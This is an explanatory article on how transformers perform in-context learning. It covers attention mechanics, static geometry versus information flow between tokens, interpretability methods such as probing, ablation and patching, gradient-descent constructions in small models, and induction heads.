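# Explaining in-context learning: the geometry of hidden states and the flow of information between tokens

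## How a prompt becomes a prediction

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task that examples or patterns in its prompt specify, while the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed. A short example comes from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026):

> Germany: Berlin, Greece: Athens, Japan:

A good model continues with "Tokyo", although the prompt contains no explicit request for a capital. The two finished pairs are *demonstrations*, or input-output examples, and "Japan" is the *query*, the final input, whose output the model must produce. If the demonstrations were "Germany: German, Greece: Greek", the correct output for the same query would be "Japanese". An explanation of in-context learning therefore has to show how the model combines the task shown by the demonstrations with the country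 given in the query.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use the term more widely, for any use of earlier context that improves later predictions, from matching a pronoun to its noun to following instructions. Learning from demonstrations is one narrow case of this. Under either definition, the ability needs no training rule of its own. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as a way of using the probabilities a model has already learned by predicting the next piece of text: the prompt encodes a small dataset, and a likely continuation is one that fits that dataset.

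There are two competing kinds of explanation for in-context learning. *Static geometry* describes how the model's internal vectors lie relative to each other at a chosen layer, such as which are close, which form clusters, and which directions separate them. *Token interaction* describes how information passes from one position in the prompt to another. The right kind of explanation for a question depends on how the model produces its internal vectors.

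### Ten columns and a stack of layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every country, city and punctuation mark in the example is one token, the prompt has ten tokens, and the last is a colon. The computation can be laid out as a grid with a column for each of the ten positions and a row for each layer. Every cell holds a vector, which in large models is a list of thousands of numbers, and the model computes the rows from bottom to top.

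The bottom row holds the *input embeddings*. The model looks these up in a table, so a comma starts with the same vector in every text. Some models add a second vector for the token's position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. In these models, the final colon's starting vector also depends on how many tokens precede it, but not on which ones.

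Each layer adds two updates to the vector in every column. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the layer in this form (leaving out a rescaling step):

$$h'_t = h_t + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_t), \qquad h_t^{\text{new}} = h'_t + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_t)$$

Here $t$ is the position, Attn is attention and MLP is a feed-forward layer. The resulting vector is the *hidden state* at that position and layer.

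Attention consists of several *heads* working in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from every hidden state by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query vector $q = W_Q h$, a key vector $k = W_K h$ and a value vector $v = W_V h$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query of the prompt; the shared name is an accident.) Zhao's gloss is that the query vector is a request, the key an address and the value the stored content. The head compares the request at position $t$ with every address up to $t$, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of contents to column $t$:

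$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}, \qquad o_t = W_O\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\,v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the matches on a comparable scale as $d$ changes. Suppose the final colon's scaled matches with "Berlin", "Athens" and "Japan" are 2, 1 and 0, and its matches with all other positions are low enough that their weights are negligible. The three weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the colon receives the three tokens' contents in those proportions.

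The sums stop at $t$ because these transformers are causal, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden states from "Germany" to "Athens" are therefore identical whether the query is Japan or Peru. Any task information the model computes at those positions does not depend on the query, and the model can combine it with the query only at "Japan" or at the colon after it.

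The feed-forward layer then rewrites each column separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Once the right information is in the column, this layer can do much of the computation. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied how models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters perform in-context tasks such as naming capitals. They found that a key part of the mechanism was a simple addition to the hidden state, typically made by feed-forward layers.

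At the top of the grid, the model scores every token $w$ in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of its *unembedding vector* $u_w$ with the last column's final hidden state. A last normalisation turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable next token is "Tokyo" if $u_{\text{Tokyo}}$ has the largest dot product.

### Only attention crosses between columns

The table lookup, the rescaling, the feed-forward layer and the unembedding each work within a single column. Only attention moves information between columns, so attention heads must have carried anything about capitals, or even Japan, into the final colon's hidden state, directly or through other columns.

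Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turned this observation into a theorem and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. They wanted to know which parts of a prompt can influence a model's output. Take one head, and make a small change to the hidden state at an earlier position $s$. The change can affect the head's output at $t$ through the content $v_s$ or through the address $k_s$, which shifts the weights. If $\delta$ is the small change, the output shifts, to first order, by one term for each route:

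$$\underbrace{a_{ts}\,W_O W_V\,\delta}_{\text{content}} \;+\; \underbrace{a_{ts}\,\frac{q_t\cdot(W_K\,\delta)}{\sqrt d}\;W_O\,(v_s-m_t)}_{\text{address}}$$

where $m_t$ is the weighted mix of contents before $W_O$ acts on it. Both terms carry the factor $a_{ts}$. If the head puts no weight on $s$, a small change at $s$ does not pass through it. Chaining this result over the layers gives the theorem: where no route of attention leads from one position to another, the first has no first-order effect on the second.

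In practice, the theorem seldom rules out a connection, because attention weights outside the mask are small but hardly ever exactly zero. Xu and colleagues also proved that a head can give a position a large attention weight without the output depending on it, and that a position with a small weight can determine the output. Attention weights therefore show the routes information could take, and finding the ones the model uses takes further work. The theorem also needs amending for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers, because state-space layers carry information between positions too.

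### Three things called "static"

Researchers who study the geometry of a model's vectors may mean any of three objects, which differ greatly in what they could explain.

The final colon has the same input embedding whether it follows a list of capitals, a list of languages or a recipe, so that vector alone cannot reveal the task or, in this prompt, the country. All ten input embeddings in order carry the same information as the prompt, so they determine the answer only in the trivial sense that the prompt does. It would be more informative to find a simple operation on them that gives the right answer, and for certain tasks one exists. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (2024), a model that predicts a missing word from its neighbours' embeddings, ignoring their order, was trained on an artificial corpus of sentences about countries. It then completed country-capital prompts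 correctly 65 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the number of demonstrations. Even there, pooling the embeddings is a crude form of interaction between tokens, though it has no intermediate steps worth studying.

Each row of hidden states in the grid depends only on the row beneath it, so the complete row at, say, layer 12 determines everything above it. Someone with all ten vectors from that row and the weights of the later layers can compute the answer without the earlier layers. The final column's vector alone is not enough, because the heads of layer 13 can still fetch information from "Athens" or "Japan", which makes the column's next state depend on all ten vectors at layer 12. Two prompts could therefore have nearly the same vector at the final colon halfway up and still end in different answers. The final column is sufficient by itself only above the last layer at which heads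 fetch anything relevant, and finding that layer takes experiments.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard causal transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts produced the same state. In principle, then, the final colon's vector identifies the entire prompt, and with it the answer. But the differences between vectors may be minute, and the later layers attend to the other positions again rather than reconstructing the prompt from this one vector. Even the paper's method for recovering a prompt uses the hidden states at every position, and efficient recovery from the last vector alone is left to future work. "The last position does not determine the rest" is a statement about how the model computes,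 so the theorem does not contradict it.

The final hidden state of the last token does fix the output, because only the unembedding comes after it. The model scores "Tokyo" above another token $w$ exactly when $(u_{\text{Tokyo}}-u_w)\cdot h$ is positive, so the geometry of this one vector predicts the model's answer perfectly, but almost by definition. The model could produce the same vector by identifying the task from the demonstrations and recalling a fact, or by copying "Tokyo" from an earlier line of a longer prompt, and the vector may not show which happened.

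Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is the input embedding plus every update that attention and feed-forward layers wrote into that column. The score of "Tokyo" can be split into the same terms, which shows which components raised it. However, an attention head's term depends on what the head found in other columns, and the sum doesn't show what information those columns held.

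### Four meanings of "understand"

Someone who claims to understand in-context learning may mean that they can predict accuracy, such as which prompts the model will complete correctly or how many demonstrations it needs. They may mean that they can locate information, for instance by showing that the final colon's hidden state at layer 15 distinguishes "name the capital" from "name the language". They may mean that they can explain how the information got there, including which positions it came from, in what order and through which heads. Or they may mean that they can predict the effect of a change, such as swapping a demonstration, removing a head or adding a vector to a hidden state.

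The final hidden state is enough to predict the model's output perfectly, but it explains almost nothing about how the model produced that output. Barez and colleagues stress that locating a behaviour does not explain it, since a component with a strong effect may hold only a small part of the mechanism. They add that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may not give reliable control. Suppose the task can be read from the layer-15 hidden state at the final colon. Information from each demonstration may have moved there directly, or the model may first have combined information from the Berlin pair with information at "Athens" and then moved the result to the colon. The vector could look the same in both cases, but deleting the first demonstration may have different effects.

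The example suggests that the static picture should be enough when we change a whole row of hidden states, because only the layers above then matter, not how those states were produced. A change to a demonstration has to pass through the lower layers first, so its effect on layer 15 cannot be predicted from a description of that layer on the old prompt.

### Four instruments

Most of the evidence on in-context learning comes from four methods. Two of them observe hidden states and two interfere with them.

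Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a collection of hidden states, subtracts their average and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Plotting the first two directions gives a flat picture of a space with thousands of dimensions. If the states at the final colon form one cluster per task, they differ substantially by task, but this doesn't show that the model uses the difference. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and reported both without error on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. The leading components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. The absence of clusters in a PCA plot is therefore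 weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. It can find information that PCA overlooks, since it searches for a named property instead of for variance. High accuracy establishes that the property is decodable. The information may still be a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a flexible probe may work out the property for itself. (If nearly every prompt leaves its own trace in the last hidden state, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, a powerful enough decoder could in principle extract almost anything.) Two precautions that Barez and colleagues recommend are to keep the probe simple and to compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on random labels. A further step, *amnesic probing*, removes the probe's direction $w$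 from the hidden state,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and lets the model carry on. If its answers get worse, the information probably mattered. If they do not, the model may have had another copy.

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution and checking what the model then gets wrong. The simplest version replaces a head's output with zeros, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Another version substitutes the head's average output. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zeroing deletes both what the head always contributes and what it contributes to this prompt in particular, while substituting the average keeps the constant part. A head that signals "a name comes next" in every prompt might therefore look vital to the capitals task under zeroing and irrelevant under averaging.

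If ablating a component damages the model's performance, the model relied on that component for something. A lack of damage is weaker evidence, because later components can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that ablation can therefore underestimate a component and misattribute what it did. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which later components made up for about 70% of the original effect, so measuring only the remaining drop would have captured less than a third of the component's contribution.

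*Patching* is more selective. It copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another run on a different prompt. Suppose we run the model on the capitals prompt and save the final colon's hidden state at some layer. We then run it on "Germany: German, Greece: Greek, Japan:" and overwrite the same cell with the saved vector. If the answer changes from "Japanese" to "Tokyo", that one vector was enough to switch the task. The experiments on task vectors build on this idea. Because the two prompts share their format and query, the experiment doesn't show where the model keeps the country. To test that, we would keep the demonstrations fixed and change Japan to Peru.

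The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, from inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the clean one was necessary. Suppose the answer needs the country from one head and the task from another, and the corrupted prompt changes both. Restoring only one head does not restore the answer, while corrupting either one ruins it. If the two heads are instead redundant, restoring one is enough, and corrupting only one does no harm.

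How much we can learn from patching depends on where in the grid we patch. A clean activation from a high layer already includes the results of the computation in the layers below. Copying the last column's final hidden state always restores the answer by construction, and so does copying a complete row at any layer. Copying only the final colon's state at a middle layer is a real test, because later heads will still read the surrounding columns, which come from the other prompt.

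Patching results hold for the pairs of prompts that a researcher chose. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the measure of success or the way the prompt is corrupted can change which components look important. A patched run may also be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often produce vectors unlike any that the model forms on its own. The model can then produce the right answer through a mechanism it does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over one such case. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a vector can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

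Patching can also test the information that passes between columns. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 model country-capital prompts much like the one above. They then replaced the keys and values that one position sends to another, in every layer and head at once, with those from a prompt that had random words in place of the countries and capitals. All other positions still received the original keys and values from the first position. A drop in accuracy then suggests that the model relied on that particular connection, say from "Athens" to the final colon, and on the content that passed along it. Inspecting the colon's hidden state could not have isolated that contribution.

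## Small models in which similarity between embeddings does the work

The most complete explanations of in-context learning concern small transformers that researchers train themselves, on tasks whose rules they choose. In the simplest of these models, combining the dot products between input embeddings in one fixed way is enough to give the model's exact output.

The usual task is linear regression. Each demonstration pairs an input $x_i$ (a list of numbers) with an output $y_i$ (a single number). The same hidden rule, $y = w\cdot x$, produces every output in a prompt. Each prompt has its own $w$, so the model cannot store the rule in its weights and has to infer it from the demonstrations.

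### One layer and one weighted sum

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer can do this. They made two simplifications. Each demonstration is one token that holds $x_i$ and $y_i$ side by side, and the query's token holds $x_q$ and a zero. Attention is also *linear*, which means that it skips the exponential and the normalisation and uses the raw matches as weights:

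$$o_q = W_O\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_q)$$

Now choose the learned matrices so that the key and query vectors copy the $x$ part of a token, the value vector copies the $y$ part, and $W_O$ multiplies by a constant $\eta$. The layer's prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

This is a sum of the demonstrations' outputs, each weighted by the similarity of its input to the query.

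One step of gradient descent, a standard method for fitting a model to data, gives the same formula. Gradient descent starts from a guess for $w$, measures the error $L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$, and moves $w$ a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The gradient is $\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$. At $w=0$ it equals $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ leads to $w_1=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction $w_1\cdot x_q$ is the sum above. The transformer's output equals this prediction, but the transformer's own weights don't change.

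A construction only shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear layer on prompts with ten demonstrations, then compared its predictions on 10,000 new tasks with those of a gradient step of the best fixed size. The predictions agreed almost perfectly. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were also so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. The layer's predictions and the gradient step's worsened together on inputs larger than those in training.

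In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that such a solution minimises the training error when the inputs follow a normal distribution. In general, the best layer replaces $x_i\cdot x_q$ with $x_i^{\top}A\,x_q$, where the matrix $A$ gives less weight to directions in which inputs vary a lot. If inputs vary equally in all directions, $A$ only rescales the dot product. For $n$ demonstrations with $d$ independent standard normal numbers each, the best step size is $\eta = 1/(n+d+1)$. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) reached the same conclusion about the single step with a separate proof.

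Anyone who knows $A$ and the input embeddings can predict every output of this model and how changing the prompt will affect it. With the step size held fixed, deleting a demonstration removes its term from the sum, and doubling the demonstration's output doubles that term. Attention always carries information between columns in the same way in this model, so there is no need to track the flow.

### Where one step gives the wrong answer

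Suppose the rule is $y = 2a - b$. The demonstrations are $(1,0)$ with output 2 and $(1,1)$ with output 1, and the query is $(0,1)$, so the correct answer is $-1$. The query's dot products with the two inputs are 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.5, the layer predicts $0.5\times(2\times 0+1\times 1)=0.5$.

That is worse than predicting zero, and no positive step size would help, since the sum itself is positive. The step size that is best on average for normally distributed prompts of this shape is 0.2, which gives 0.2. (A step size of $-1$ happens to work for this query, but for the query $(1,0)$ it gives $-3$ instead of 2.)

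This is because the query equals $(1,1)-(1,0)$, so the answer is the output of $(1,1)$, which is 1, minus the output of $(1,0)$, which is 2. The correct weights are therefore $1$ for $(1,1)$ and $-1$ for $(1,0)$. But the similarity-weighted sum gives $(1,0)$ a weight of 0, because it is at right angles to the query. $(1,0)$ affects the answer only through its relation to the other demonstration.

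More layers can use that relation. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer applies the same update to every token, demonstrations included:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j-\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

The sum is over the demonstrations. After one layer, each demonstration's token holds the output minus the first step's prediction, in place of the output itself. The query's token holds the negative of its prediction, and the model flips the sign at the end.

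For $(1,1)$, the first step predicts 2, but the true output is 1, so the residual is $-1$. Half of that 2 came from the demonstration $(1,0)$. In the second layer, the query receives the residual, and its prediction drops from 0.5 to 0. Information about $(1,0)$ has therefore reached the query through $(1,1)$.

| Layers | What the demonstrations held before the last layer | Resulting weights on the outputs 2 and 1 | Prediction |
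|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 and −1 | −0.25 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 and −0.25 | −0.375 and 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Limit | close to 0 and 0 | −1 and 1 | −1 |

Progress is slow. Ten layers give about $-0.81$ and twenty about $-0.98$.

In a sense the input embeddings still determine everything. If $s$ lists the query's similarities to the demonstrations, $G$ is the table of similarities among the demonstrations and $y$ lists their outputs, the prediction after $L$ layers is

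$$\hat y_L=\eta\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} s^{\top}(I-\eta G)^{\ell}\,y$$

With one layer, $G$ does not appear. A second layer adds the term $-\eta^2 s^{\top}Gy$, which represents routes from one demonstration through another (or through itself) to the query, and each further layer allows one more hop. Similarities to the query are then not enough to determine the prediction, and deleting one demonstration changes the weights on all the others. The geometry still determines the prediction, but computing it requires carrying out the model's steps or doing the equivalent algebra.

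Under plain gradient descent, only the $y$ part of each token changes, and the heads compare the same inputs at every layer. Trained models go further. Von Oswald and colleagues found that models with several linear layers beat the same number of plain gradient steps. What matched their behaviour was a variant the researchers named GD++, in which each layer also updates the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j-\gamma\sum_i x_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

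With $\gamma=0.2$ in the example, the demonstration input $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.6,-0.2)$ and the query becomes $(-0.2,0.8)$, so their dot product changes from 0 to $-0.28$. The demonstration had zero weight for the query in the first layer, but now its similarity to the query is negative, which is the correct sign. A plot of the input embeddings would show the two vectors at right angles, not the negative similarity that the second layer uses.

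The update also speeds up the later steps. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs extend much further in one direction than in another. In the example, the sum of their squared lengths is 6.9 times as large along the strongest direction as along the weakest, and one update reduces that ratio to 1.8. Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer models that could change their inputs in this way, and the learned weights approached the pattern their theory predicted, with larger steps in later layers. Their theorems for deep models are weaker than the one for a single layer because they show only that training can settle on such a solution, not that it is the best one.

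### Lower layers that build the geometry

In these tasks, the raw inputs are already suitable vectors to compare, which is unlikely to be true of the words in an ordinary prompt. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 12-layer transformers on a task where the useful vectors had to be computed from the inputs. Each output was $y=w\cdot\Phi(x)$ plus some noise, where $\Phi$ was a small neural network that stayed the same in all prompts of an experiment and $w$ was new for each prompt. The best strategy is to compute $\Phi(x)$ for every input and then run linear regression on the results, with a mild penalty on large values of $w$. The models' errors came close to the lowest attainable.

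Inputs and outputs were separate tokens this time, as they are in a text prompt. This makes even one gradient step harder, because the step needs the product $y_i x_i$ and each token holds only $x_i$ or $y_i$. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that a single attention layer is unlikely to implement the step. An earlier layer has to combine each pair first. Von Oswald and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. When they split the pairs, a two-layer model first learned to merge neighbouring tokens and then matched one gradient step rather than two.

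Probes on the 12-layer models suggested that lower layers compute $\Phi(x_i)$ and upper layers use it for prediction. $\Phi(x_i)$ became easier to decode through the lower layers and harder again higher up, while the best possible prediction became steadily easier to decode towards the top. $\Phi(x_i)$ also appeared at the input token before it appeared at the following output token, as expected if the model copies it from one to the other. In one model the stages were quite distinct, with $\Phi$ computed at layer 5, copied at layer 6 and used for regression from layer 7.

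A model may not use information that can be decoded from its hidden states, so Guo and colleagues also ran what they call a *pasting* experiment. They cut one trained transformer after layer 4, kept the upper eight layers frozen, and gave them ordinary regression problems without $\Phi$. The upper layers had only received hidden states from the lower ones, so the researchers trained a thin adapter to put the new problems into a usable format. With a one-layer transformer as the adapter, the upper layers performed regression almost optimally. Simpler adapters, which only applied a fixed matrix to each token, gave reasonable but worse results. Placing a copy of each input beside its output beforehand improved these results slightly.

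The adapter is unlikely to have learned to do the regression itself, because a one-layer transformer trained alone on the same problems did no better than a trivial guess. The experiment shows that the upper layers *can* perform regression on vectors from another source. The probes support the inference that these layers also do so in the intact model, but the experiment does not establish it.

The result means that the choice of layer matters a great deal for static analysis. Before about layer 4, this model's hidden states lack the geometry that the regression needs, and near the top they have partly lost it. Even at the right layer, the vectors are only the input to the regression, which the model takes several more layers to compute.

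### Matching positions or recognising the task

Because every prompt has a new $w$, a regression model must work out the rule from the demonstrations. If training includes only a limited set of tasks, a model could instead memorise them all and use the prompt to identify the current one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied when a small model memorises the tasks and when it infers the rule from the demonstrations.

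Their training data came from Markov chains with ten states. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, so a ten-by-ten table of probabilities completely describes each of these chains. The researchers drew $K$ such tables at random, generated each training sequence from one of them, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state. The sequence so far shows the pattern, without separate input-output pairs, and its last state serves as the query.

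To find the circuits, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The models that ended up predicting well used one of two mechanisms.

A *statistical induction head* estimates how often each state follows the current one in a sequence. Suppose the sequence ends in state 3. The first attention layer has written into each position which state came just before it. The second layer attends to the positions whose predecessor was 3 and averages their states. This average is the estimate, and the method works even for chains that weren't in the training data.

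Gibson and colleagues call the other mechanism a *task recognition head*. The first attention layer again fetches the previous state, and the feed-forward layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these pair vectors over the whole sequence into a single task vector, instead of looking for matches. The last feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current state to give the prediction. The states must be paired before averaging because sequences such as ABABABAB and AAAABBBB contain the same states equally often, and so have the same average state. Their average pair vectors can differ, provided that a pair vector is not just the sum of one term for each state.

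Patching confirmed the role of the task vector. When the researchers inserted the second attention layer's output from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the model predicted according to B's table. Further decoding tests suggested that the vector mostly encodes which of the memorised chains is likely, rather than the transition frequencies.

Which mechanism a model ends up with depends on the number of chains in training:

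- With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorises them and never forms an induction head.
- With between 94 and roughly 7,000, an induction head forms first, but with enough further training the model goes over to memorisation.
- Above roughly 7,000, the induction head should remain indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head forms before the model memorises the chains. Memorisation takes longer with more chains, but the induction head forms at about the same time however many there are. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold is less certain because they extrapolated it from how long the switch to memorisation took at smaller $K$, and a second method gave about 5,000.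 They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the feed-forward layer that has to turn a task vector back into probabilities.

With a task recognition head, one vector at one layer contains nearly everything the model has inferred about the task, so the geometry of that vector explains a lot. An induction head produces no such vector. Its output at the last position describes only what tends to follow state 3, and if the sequence had ended in state 5, the head would have collected different information from different positions. To predict the effect of changing an earlier state, we have to know which positions the head matches. The same two-layer transformer can learn either mechanism, so we can't tell from the architecture alone which explanation applies.

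Models that use pooling can do more than memorise. In a simplified version of the task recognition circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that the model could also predict unfamiliar chains when its training was varied and its task vector had at least about 100 entries, one for each cell of the probability table.

### A prompt that only shifts the points

The average in the task recognition head is useful because the model combines neighbouring states first. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested an average without this step. They used BERT, an older language model, to embed instructions and online comments separately. They then averaged each comment's vector with an instruction's vector and trained a linear probe to detect toxicity in the result, using comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Adding an instruction changed the probe's score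 by at most 0.02 points compared with using the comments alone, whether the instruction concerned toxicity, some other task or nothing at all.

This happens because averaging a comment's vector $c$ with the instruction's vector $p$ gives $c/2+p/2$. It halves the distances between comments and shifts them all by the same $p/2$, so a linear probe can separate the two classes as well as before. When BERT processed the instruction and the comment together, the scores did change, but relevant instructions did not consistently help more than irrelevant ones.

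The control used instructions instead of demonstrations. Its outcome was almost guaranteed, but it shows what the linear attention layer adds. That layer multiplies the demonstrations' inputs with the query's, rather than simply adding a vector from the demonstrations to the query, so the same demonstrations move different queries by different amounts.

### How much carries over to large language models

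Unlike linear attention, ordinary attention has positive weights that sum to one, so a head that averages the outputs 2 and 1 can never return $-1$. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one ordinary head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer because, after training, one cancelled the unwanted part of the other. Adding the rescaling step that language models use also made the match worse. The researchers expected their account to cover only a limited part of a complex process.

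Good predictions on familiar prompts are not enough to identify the algorithm a small model uses. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on regression failed once the distribution of prompts changed. A model that computed the least-squares solution would not fail in this way, and the paper regards the pattern as consistent with memorisation. These failures are weaker evidence against gradient descent with a learned step size, because von Oswald and colleagues saw that it also deteriorates outside its training range.

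The same caution applies to large models. A model that tends to choose the label whose demonstrations lie closest to the query may be computing a similarity-weighted sum, but other computations could produce the same choices. To show that a language model performs gradient descent on its prompt, researchers would need to find the intermediate quantities, such as the unexplained part of each output, and change them.

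The mechanisms in the Markov-chain study have closer counterparts in large language models, where researchers have found both induction heads and task vectors. However, Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had yet identified a circuit that builds the task vectors in these models. Their two-layer model suggests looking for early layers that combine neighbouring tokens, a middle stage that pools the results, and later layers that apply them to the query. Its thresholds of 94 and 7,000 come from one small architecture and one kind of data, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere.

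The distinction between recognising a familiar task and working out a new one may carry over to large models. A large model's training data contains many statements about capitals, so two demonstrations may only need to indicate which known relation the prompt is about, and a single vector could convey that. If the demonstrations instead pair invented words at random and the query repeats one of them, the model cannot rely on a known relation and has to retrieve the answer from the right position in the prompt.

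## How attention carries information from the examples to the query

A language model can use an *induction circuit*, a pair of attention heads in different layers, to retrieve the partner of an invented word from earlier in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such circuits might explain most in-context learning. The paper built on the same group's earlier analysis of models with one or two layers.

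### Five tokens and two heads

Barez and colleagues illustrate the circuit with the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for one token. A model that continues the pattern predicts C.

In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current column:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
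| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| What the previous-token head adds | nothing | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after A" |

In a later layer, the *induction head* computes a query vector at position 5 from the current token, B. This query matches keys that encode "after B". Only position 3 has such a key, because the previous-token head wrote there that the preceding token was B. The induction head therefore attends mainly to position 3 and copies that position's own token, C, into column 5, which raises the score of C.

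Let $e_i$ be the input embedding at position $i$ and $P$ the matrix that the previous-token head applies to what it copies. If we ignore all other updates, column $i$ then holds $e_i + P e_{i-1}$, and the induction head's match between positions 5 and $i$ includes the term

$$(W_Q e_5)\cdot(W_K P\, e_{i-1})$$

Suppose that, after scaling, this term equals $\beta$ when the token before position $i$ is B, and zero otherwise. Position 3 then receives a weight of $e^\beta/(e^\beta+4)$, which is 83% for $\beta=3$ and 97% for $\beta=5$. The remaining weight may still be useful. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can blend estimates from longer and shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did when an exact match was rare. When attention scores are very large, the circuit just counts exact matches.

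A single layer can't do the same job. Following the pattern, the next token should be C after A B C A B, but A after B A C A B. Both sequences have C at position 3 and B at position 5. In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 depends only on C and perhaps on the position number, so its match with the final B is the same in both sequences. Column 3 contains the information that C followed B only after the previous-token head has run, and a dot product can then detect it. The similarity that the induction head relies on is therefore a product of earlier interaction between tokens.

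### Is copying the basis of in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice in the same order. The head must attend from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, and must raise the probability of that following token. The usual measure, the *prefix-matching score*, is the average of this attention weight over the repeated tokens. For A B C A B, it averages the weight from position 4 to position 2 and the weight from position 5 to position 3.

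Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads could also match *similar* tokens, such as a word and its translation, and that this looser matching accounts for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads formed early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as the models became much better at using context. Changes to the architecture that shifted the timing of one event also shifted the other. They considered this strong causal evidence for small models without feed-forward layers, but they had mainly correlations to support the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

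One measure of in-context learning is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Texts often repeat themselves, so a model could improve on this measure just by learning to copy. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) separated in-context learning from copying with a training method called Hapax, named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one model, they ignored the prediction error on any token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the context, which removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal.

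The Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Learning from fewer tokens alone does not explain the drop. When Şahin and colleagues instead ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the model copied with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 training steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

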